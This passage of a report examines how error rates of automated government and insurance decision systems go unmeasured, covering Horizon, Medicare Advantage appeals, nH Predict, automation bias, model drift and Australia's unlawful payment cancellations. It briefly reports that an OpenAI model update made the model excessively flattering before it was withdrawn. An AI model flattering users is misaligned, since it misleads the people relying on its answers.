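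### Supplier secrecy

Many public bodies buy their systems because they lack the data or staff to build them. Suppliers rarely disclose the inputs or methods, which they protect as trade secrets, and privacy concerns often prevent anyone from publishing the case data. As Liu and colleagues point out, buyers can't rely on suppliers' performance figures, because these usually come from a different population or setting.

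One example is a tool from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it issued alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

The researchers found this from the alerts and the patients' records, without Epic's source code. So a hospital can usually count errors using its own records, even though secrecy makes them hard to explain and hard for outsiders to count. Someone accused on the basis of a computer's output is in a much worse position when the accuser and the supplier hold all the records.

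### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for it. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters. Horizon's figures largely determined whether a sub-postmaster appeared to owe money, although the system was not designed to make decisions about people.

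The law made those figures hard to challenge. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997.

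A prosecutor can therefore present a computer's output without proving that the system is reliable. If the defendant produces some evidence that the system might have malfunctioned, the prosecution must then prove to the criminal standard that it worked. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for raising a doubt as low in principle. The Law Commission expected the arrangement to work fairly, but according to Mason's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Commission based its recommendation on simple breath-testing devices.

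For sub-postmasters, the threshold was high. They could see that the accounts did not balance, but to show that Horizon was the cause they needed fault reports, system logs or source code, and an expert to interpret them. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) lists the main barriers as the lack of these records and of technical knowledge, and the price of experts. The difficulty was circular, because a defendant needed access to the system to find the evidence that would cast doubt on it. Mason adds that judges have often refused requests for more records on procedural grounds or because of the cost.

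It took a large group lawsuit with extensive expert evidence to establish in court that Horizon contained defects that could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. Mr Justice Fraser made that finding in December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*.

The Post Office could still have measured how often Horizon was wrong, but the legal presumption that computers work correctly removed one of the strongest reasons to do so, because prosecutors could win cases without knowing the error rate.

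Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon injustices. According to DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. Mason wants the presumption abolished, but he accepts that outside road traffic cases there is little or no case law in which a party expressly relied on it. He argues, though, that the prosecutor did so at the trial of the sub-postmistress Seema Misra. If the Post Office had disclosed the faults, defendants could probably have met the low threshold for rebutting the presumption. But a duty to prove that Horizon was reliable would have made the faults harder to hide, so the presumption and the failures to disclose could both have contributed.

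### The case for reform, and where it stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would not cover material that a device merely records, including text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

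Lawal and colleagues want the prosecution to prove that software-generated evidence is reliable. They would apply the least scrutiny to regulated devices that follow fixed rules and the most to complex systems whose outputs are probabilities. They argue mainly that the present rule requires an accused person to disprove evidence that only the accuser can examine.

The main argument against a full reversal is that it would take too much time. The UK government warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow down cases, since computer evidence is now common in prosecutions for fraud and sexual offences. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* argues that the presumption needs revision but that proving the accuracy of all computer evidence would waste scarce court time. Mason's proposal addresses much of this objection. The two sides would first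 agree which electronic evidence they accept, and the court would order technical disclosure and expert evaluation only for the rest, such as a disputed Horizon shortfall. Most emails and text messages would need no proof.

Members of the House of Lords have tried to change the law. Baroness Kidron proposed overturning the presumption in both civil and criminal cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to a different bill that would have brought back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

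But on 10 March, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish complained in the Lords that the "absurdity" remained in place and asked the minister to follow the matter up through the rules of criminal and civil procedure. The Ministry of Justice's web page is now marked as published by the previous government, and it still carries the promise of a summary of responses "in due course". The presumption therefore appears to remain in force in late 2026.

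### Systems that escape the label

Many testing and disclosure rules apply only to systems with a label such as "high-risk", and the organisation using the system often decides whether the label applies. A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. When the state's technology department asked 204 agencies for the first inventory, none of the 198 that replied reported having any such systems, but a year later agencies reported six in use.

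The technology department attributed the higher count to more thorough checking, including meeting with agencies to question them about their systems. Most of the increase did not come from new technology. According to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, the prison service had been using COMPAS, one of the six systems, for at least a decade. The unemployment agency, which had also reported nothing, had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

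Agencies also withdrew seven systems from the second inventory after deciding they did not meet the legal definition. Most of these withdrawals look reasonable, since they included a cybersecurity tool and two systems for transport research. The bigger gap is that none of the six systems in use that remained in the inventory has a published error rate. Some of these figures may exist, since the unemployment agency says it uses false positives to assess its fraud tool and the prison service commissions validation studies of COMPAS. The entries for Proctorio and Turnitin list no accuracy measure.

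The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept several tools out of the federal "high-impact" category and its safeguards, arguing that a person reviews their output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, discusses the surveillance towers on the border. Their software detects objects, judges whether they are likely to be people and alerts border agents. DHS argues that the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

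Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. This is a strong argument about where DHS sends its agents but a weaker one about arrests, because an agent who arrives can see whether the alert was for a person or a cow. But when the towers miss someone, no alert sends an agent to look, so human review can't reveal those errors.

Public registers of algorithms are supposed to let outsiders check these systems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined one Dutch city's register entry for Avola, software that applies welfare eligibility rules and advises caseworkers. The entry answered "Yes" to whether the city had assessed the software's effect on fundamental rights, but gave no details of the assessment.

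The city let the researchers read the assessment. In the section on error metrics, the people who filled in the form had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". The city could hardly know that errors were marginal without counting them. They may well be rare, since Avola applies written rules, but it can still reach a wrong result from out-of-date personal records. A city employee suggested that the people filling in the form had lacked the expertise or the time. The supplier may also have run better tests that were never recorded on the form. This is one system in one city, but it shows how a register can truthfully record that an assessment took place when nobody has measured the errors.

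### What a decision to measure would cure

| Cause | Would ordering a count cure it? |
|---|---|
| Cost of re-examination | Usually. A sample costs far less than checking every case. |
| Figures that track savings or speed | Yes. The organisation can report errors alongside them. |
| Avoiding a high-risk label, or thin register entries | Yes. An organisation can count and publish errors whatever the label. |
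| Supplier secrecy | Usually, if the organisation holds the decisions and the case files. |
| Presumption that computers work | Only for the system's owner. A defendant can't order a count. |
| Selective labels | No. Someone must also change how the system treats some cases, or find the outcomes elsewhere. |
| Disputed right answers | No. People must first agree on a standard, or accept a proxy and its limits. |

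Even where an error rate could be measured if someone ordered it, the person with that power usually works for the organisation that a bad result would embarrass. California's agencies reported their six systems only after another department started asking questions.

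## Can appeals, complaints and human reviewers stand in for measurement?

An organisation that has never counted its errors can usually point to two safeguards. People can appeal against a decision, and staff check the software's output or sign it off. Both produce figures, such as the share of appeals that succeed or the share of recommendations that staff overrule, and people often quote these as if they were error rates.

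### What a reversal rate leaves open

Suppose that people appeal a share *a* of the decisions that went against them, and that a share *r* of those appeals succeeds. Assume also that the appeal body always gets the answer right. Then the wrong decisions found on appeal make up *a* × *r* of the total. Nobody has checked the remaining 1 − *a*, which could all be right or all be wrong, so

*ar* ≤ share of adverse decisions that were wrong ≤ *ar* + (1 − *a*).

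In Michigan, 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud findings from the MiDAS period were appealed, or about 7%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave no reversal rate for those appeals, but it reported that judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions they heard in the year to September 2016. If the same rate applied to the fraud appeals, between 3% and 96% of the fraud findings were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed findings were wrong.

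The gap between the two bounds is always 1 − *a*, whatever the reversal rate, so only more appeals would narrow it, however good the judges were. Nine in ten of the people accused would have had to appeal to narrow the range to ten percentage points.

An official who extrapolated from appeals instead of using the bounds would probably have badly underestimated Michigan's error rate. Assuming that the unappealed decisions resembled the appealed ones would put the rate at 41%, but the agency's later review found that 70% of the unappealed findings were wrong. The comparison is rough, because the 41% covers disputes of every kind and judges often heard facts that the agency had never seen.

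### Who does not appeal

Michigan's result may seem backwards, because wrong decisions ought to be more common among the appealed cases than among the rest. People who can prove their innocence have more reason to appeal than people who really did hide earnings.

However, an appeal also takes money, time and an understanding of the rules, and people with strong cases can lack these. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations informed by a workshop of American officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. It points out that people on low incomes often can't pay a lawyer and that free legal services have very little capacity. The procedures can be confusing even without new technology, and they take time away from work or from caring for relatives. People also need to know that software affected their case and what evidence would change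 the result, and a letter that reports only the outcome doesn't tell them either of these things.

The first effect makes a reversal rate overstate the error rate among all adverse decisions, and the second makes it understate that rate. The relative size of the two effects differs between systems, so there is no standard correction.

Appeals also reveal almost nothing about false negatives, since the people who gain from them have no reason to complain.

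### Medicare Advantage denials

The largest published set of appeal figures comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits to about 33 million Americans. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the figures don't separate those decisions from the ones people made without AI.

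KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires authorization for far fewer services and had a much lower reversal rate in 2022, the latest year with comparable figures.

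The last column below applies the formula to these figures.

| | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of adverse decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | 7.3% | 41% (all agency cases) | 3% to 96% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

Although the reversal rates run from 29% to 81%, the ranges in the last column are nearly the same. Nobody can tell from these figures whether Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly deny care more often than the government does.

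Even the lower bound may include denials that were reasonable given the information the insurer had. KFF notes that an insurer may overturn a denial because the original request lacked a required document. In such cases, the patient still had to wait for care that the insurer eventually approved.

A high reversal rate can also mean that the appeals process works. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This does not happen in Medicaid managed care or the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more closely. This may help explain why reversal rates differed across the three markets in 2025, the latest year with data. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer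 Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces.

The fall in Medicare Advantage's reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% does not show that decisions improved. The newer figure covers only six insurers and excludes urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. It is also less useful, because the federal rule behind it requires insurers to publish the share of appeals that succeed but not how many appeals they received. Without *a*, nobody can calculate the bounds. An insurer can also report a reversal rate of 0% without saying whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

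### The nH Predict lawsuit

In the spring of 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long they will need care after leaving hospital.

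News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that this number is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter's correction is more credible because he is a prominent critic of the insurance industry. If 0.2% is the share of denials that were appealed, the true share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to 99.98%.

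The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth undermined the appeals process. They say that patients who win an appeal immediately receive a new denial, and that the company pays the few claims that get close to a final ruling before one is issued. Medicare patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeals process before they can sue. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused the plaintiffs from this requirement, partly because the alleged practices, if they occurred, would make the process futile. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and it has not found that they are. It dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two to proceed, both based on the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

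UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that some 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by its examples, can approve care but can't deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide each case individually without relying on the tool.

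This is a serious defence against a claim that software replaced the doctors, but it does not settle how much the tool affects decisions. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient's stay should continue, so a short estimate could bring a case up for a decision sooner, even if the physician never sees the estimate. Potter adds that, according to internal documents reported in the press, naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

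The court has since made it easier to find out how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because the district court extended one deadline on 1 September and told the parties to propose changes to the others, and Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on 18 September. Three years after the first complaint, no court has decided how the company used the tool, and nobody has published a count of how often it led to a wrong denial.

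### Why reviewers agree with the software

Like UnitedHealth, HMRC and the Department of Homeland Security have answered criticism by pointing to the people who make the final decision, HMRC over Child Benefit and the department over its border towers. Whether this is reassuring depends on how often those people notice when the software is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion because it comes from an automated system, even when there are reasons to doubt it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how this bias can turn human review into what one researcher has called "quasi-automation". If an officer accepts a recommendation mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if the officer signs it. The EDPS gives the example of Durham police in England,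 whose officers had the final say over whether a suspect went into a rehabilitation programme but frequently followed the system's risk score.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine for reasons other than trust. According to the EDPS, a reviewer may feel unqualified to challenge a complex calculation, or may fear blame for overruling a recommendation that later proves correct. Agreeing is safer for the reviewer, because someone who accepts a wrong recommendation can say they followed the system, while someone who wrongly overrules it has to answer for the mistake alone.

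Reviewers may also have too little time to form a view of their own. Potter reports that plaintiffs suing the insurer Cigna over a different system, PxDx, allege that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors can't have read the files, and their signatures added nothing to the software's decisions.

### What experiments have found

The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, on the standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong.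 Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Doctors trained in AI were still misled by faulty AI advice in a study by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed at least 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Because only half of their cases contained bad advice, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 23 percentage points than 12.

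Both experiments used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce, and the participants knew that no patient would be harmed. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. Real stakes might make reviewers more careful, but someone who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one closely.

Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's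 approval. Staff did not catch every error, but they did better than automation bias alone would predict.

The difference may lie in what the reviewers knew. The Allegheny staff had evidence independent of the score because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. The radiologists had only the image that the supposed AI had already rated. Michigan's investigators were even worse off when they relied on the same averaged wages as the software. A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs can catch errors in its reasoning but can't tell whether those inputs are wrong.

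### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can often escape such a restriction by adding a person to the process.

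Green reads the research as suggesting that people can't reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the policies require them to do. He argues that because the policies still treat a reviewer's presence as a reason to allow the algorithm, governments can adopt a faulty tool with a false sense of security. When the tool fails, the agency and the supplier can pass the blame to the junior official who approved the output.

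The second step depends on the first, because if reviewers caught most errors, their presence would be a good reason to allow the tool. The mammography and ChatGPT experiments support Green, but the Allegheny study suggests his claim is too broad for reviewers who have independent information. His survey also can't show what agencies would have done without the oversight rules. Some might have rejected their faulty tools, but others would surely have used them without a reviewer.

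The argument is strongest against agencies that offer human review in place of evidence. Green wants an agency to show that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, though he does not want to remove people from decisions. This requirement is part of a wider scheme of institutional review, which a later section describes. An agency could answer him with measurements of how often its reviewers caught errors, but few seem to have made them.

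### Errors that only a challenge would find

Appeals and complaints can still uncover faults that measurement would miss. Suppose a programming mistake harms ten people in a year with 100,000 decisions. A random sample of 400 decisions has only about a 4% chance of including any of them. If each of the ten has a one in ten chance of appealing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

People can also use an appeal to challenge the standard by which an agency judges its own decisions, as they did when they argued that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful. Landau and colleagues list other ways a decision can go wrong, including irrelevant data, rules that don't reflect the law and staff who misread a recommendation. The person affected may notice any of these, because they know their own circumstances better than the agency does.

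Appeals can reveal a system's faults only if someone treats them as evidence about the system as well as about individual cases. Michigan's agency failed to do this after a judge blamed MiDAS for a wrong fraud finding. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number of challenges and the reasons for them, and treat a high rate as a possible reason to redesign or withdraw the system. They also recommend keeping records of each software version so that staff can reproduce a contested decision. An agency that loses an appeal can then use these records to search for everyone else affected by the same fault, including people who never appealed.

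### Reading override and appeal rates

The share of recommendations that reviewers overrule is as ambiguous as the reversal rate. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers overrule, and *w* the share of correct recommendations that they overrule by mistake. Then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

A manager who sees a low override rate can't tell whether the system is accurate or the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose reviewers overrule 2% of recommendations and never overrule a correct one. The software is wrong 2% of the time if they catch every error, 10% if they catch one in five (about as often as the least experienced radiologists did), and 40% if they catch one in twenty.

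An agency can find out which it has by slipping cases with known wrong recommendations into its reviewers' work, much as airport security services test screeners with fake weapons. This gives an estimate of *c*, and similar tests with correct recommendations give *w*. The agency can then rearrange the formula to estimate the error rate:

*e* = (override rate − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

If the planted cases are easier to spot than real errors, *c* will be too high and the agency will underestimate how often its software is wrong. When *c* and *w* are close together, the reviewers barely distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, and the override rate carries almost no information about errors.

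Appeal figures are most useful as counts and as changes over time. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 380,000 denials in 2024, so a great many patients had to fight for care, whatever share of all denials was wrong. A sudden rise in challenges, like HMRC's surge in calls, is also worth investigating at once, provided the agency allows for growth in the number of cases. A sudden fall is harder to interpret, because decisions may have improved or the agency may have made appealing more difficult.

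## Do systems that nobody corrects get worse over time?

Many systems get worse over time if nobody corrects them. A program that applies fixed rules will treat the same facts the same way in ten years, but its error rate rises when something around it changes, such as the people it assesses, the law it is supposed to apply or the data that staff enter. A system's own past decisions can also distort that data.

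### When the world changes

Let *x* be what a system records about a case, such as a claimant's job and income, and *y* the right answer, such as whether the claim is valid. P(*x*) is how common each kind of case is, and P(*y*|*x*) is how likely each answer is to be right for that kind of case. Together they determine the error rate of software that doesn't change, so a change in either can raise it.

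A change in P(*x*) is called covariate shift. Suppose a fraud check is wrong about 3% of employees and 15% of self-employed people. If the self-employed grow from 10% of claimants to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 4.2% to 6.6%, even though the error rate within each group stays the same.

Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), which means the correct answer for the same facts has changed. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, gives the example of a hospital that changes its diagnostic rules, so a scan once classified as diseased is now classified as healthy. The guide also describes prior probability shift, a change in how common each answer is, such as when an epidemic makes a disease more frequent.

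Prior probability shift, here a change in the share of claims that are wrongly paid, might explain why the share of the British housing-benefit algorithm's flags that were wrong doubled to two thirds. After that doubling, there were four times as many wrong flags for each correct one. If the algorithm was still as good at telling claims apart, the ratio of correctly paid to wrongly paid claims must also have quadrupled. The wrongly paid share would have had to fall from, say, 20% to about 6%, which would be surprising unless the pilot had screened unusually suspicious claims. The department could find out whether the share is that low by checking a random sample of all the claims it screens.

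Such changes can be abrupt. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis tool described earlier because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had caused spurious alerts, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues recounted in 2021. The extra alerts were hard to miss, but if the pandemic had instead made the tool fail to flag patients with sepsis, the hospital might have taken much longer to notice.

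### How models age

In 2017 Sharon Davis and colleagues published an unusually long test of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. They built the models from a year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then applied them to the next nine years of admissions. The models remained good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but they increasingly overstated the risk itself, a problem known as calibration drift. If a hospital acts on every score above a fixed level, this drift will lead it to treat more and more patients who don't need treatment. Testing only the ranking won't reveal the problem.

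Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, asked whether models decline even when nothing dramatic happens. They collected 32 sets of records on weather, flight delays, waiting times at hospital clinics and share prices, and excluded any with abrupt changes. They trained four standard types of model on a year of data and tested them at random later dates, in 20,000 simulated deployments. They measured ageing by

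relative error = MSE(*t* + *d*) / MSE(*t*),

where MSE is the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome), *t* is the date of training and *d* is the model's age. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of model and data and found that 91% got worse with age. Some declined gradually, but others worked well for a year or more and then failed suddenly. Sometimes the typical error hardly changed while the worst errors grew, so an average would have hidden the decline. On one set of weather records, a neural network began to decline after a year while a simple regression stayed accurate throughout. They conclude that watching for changes in the data is not enough to tell when a model needs attention.

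The 91% is the share of combinations that declined, not a measure of how much they declined. A doubled error may be harmless if the original error was tiny. All the models predicted quantities such as temperature or delay, and none made decisions about people. The study is good evidence that an untouched model often gets worse, but it doesn't show how fast a benefits or lending system would.

### Software and staff that change

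A supplier can change a language model that an organisation uses over the internet, so the organisation's test results may apply to a version it no longer uses. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%. These models are long out of date, but the problem remains. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to a later model, GPT-4o, that made it excessively flattering. The company's tests before release had looked good, but users complained, and it began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

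Suppliers often let customers stay on a date-stamped version of a model, which prevents unannounced changes until the supplier retires that version. The customer then has to test the replacement.

The people who work with a system may also lose skill over time. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. But if the doctors lost some skill, they would also be less able to notice the AI's mistakes.

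### One word in Australian law

Australia pays income support to unemployed people on condition that they look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since 2018 a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Private employment agencies record most missed tasks, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, imposes financial penalties.

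People who collect five demerits in six months enter the "penalty zone" if Services Australia considers them capable of meeting their requirements. There, the first failure costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. At the third, Services Australia cancelled the payment, and the person had to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law said officials "must" impose the penalty if a person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". An official who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response. Cancelling it might be wrong if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

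Nobody changed the software when the law changed, so it kept cancelling payments in cases where the old law had required cancellation but the new law made it unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that when officials recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the software immediately cancelled the payment. Officials had no opportunity to decide otherwise, and they did not consider whether to cancel.

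### Why the agencies missed it

DEWR thought the amendment would only give existing practice a better legal basis. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on the draft was "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised the matter again.

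The agencies' quality checks were unlikely to catch the fault either. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but it assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that these tests also checked whether the software complied with the law.

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It did not pause the cancellations until 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023 but thought it had enough information to do so once the draft arrived. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR had chosen to make job seekers bear the risk of its legal uncertainty.

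### Who lost their payments

The system made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

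All 985 decisions were legally wrong because nobody had considered whether to cancel the payments. DEWR reviewed the cases to assess whether each person would have kept their payments if an official had considered it, and by 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, or 68%. That is only a rough estimate of how many would have kept their payments, because DEWR initially recommended nothing for people whose files contained too little information.

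By the same date, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process neither fair nor reasonable. People had to find evidence of losses from up to three years earlier, although the agencies had made the mistake. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when or why it had cancelled their payment.

DEWR also had difficulty pausing the cancellations. On 24 September 2024 it paused a second type of cancellation, which applied to people who did not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. The system wrongly cancelled another 45 payments after that. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning job seekers that their next failure might end their payments, although DEWR had paused that penalty seven months earlier.

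### Where the framework stands in late 2026

In December 2025 the government funded more compensation and promised that people would decide whether to reduce or cancel payments for missed tasks. On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two parts of the framework, cancellations for not getting back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. The power used for the 985 unlawful cancellations remains paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, expected it to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

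Many more people may be owed money. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* invites claims over four-week cancellations made between December 2020 and December 2025, which generally happened too early because of an IT fault. It also covers cancellations since April 2022 for refusing or leaving work, if the decision-maker may not have used proper discretion. DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026.

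The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia estimates that roughly 310,000 people lost payments illegally. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement with other groups, repeats that estimate and adds that the four-week rule led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year. At that rate, there would have been about 300,000 cancellations between December 2020 and the pause in September 2024. So 310,000 is plausible as a count of cancellations, though some people may have lost payments more than once, and some would have lost them a little later anyway.

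The groups also object that DEWR restarted cancellations without the safeguards in the Digital Protections Framework. DEWR consulted the public on a draft of the framework in September 2026 but has still not adopted it. The objection is strong because the 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also requires these safeguards.

### Old faults and new ones

The consultancy Deloitte reviewed DEWR's software and found clear signs that it had deteriorated. According to Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), programmers had dealt with new laws and technical faults by writing fixes directly into the code, bypassing the part meant to hold the rules. This left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code, with no proper record of how they fitted together, and made each further change more likely to break something.

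DEWR says that in July 2023 it found faults that had wrongly given people demerits and penalties, affecting 1,165 people. While fixing them, its staff introduced another fault that wrongly penalised 73 more. A third problem, found in May 2024, affected 88.

But the faults behind the first and third incidents dated from the original 2018 design, which did not code the policy correctly. They account for 1,253 of the 1,326 people affected (94%), so most of the known harm from these incidents came from faults present from the start. DEWR may also have known about one of these faults earlier than it said. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in April 2020 DEWR's IT staff identified the fault that affected the 1,165 people.

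The review covered only DEWR's own software, not Services Australia's systems or the decisions people made. Deloitte (2025) later apologised to DEWR for the poor quality of its full report and for failures in its internal review. It also corrected faulty citations in the statement and said its findings were unaffected. These problems call for some caution, but the Ombudsman's separate investigation supports the review's main conclusion that the software did not follow the law.

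### When a system creates its own data

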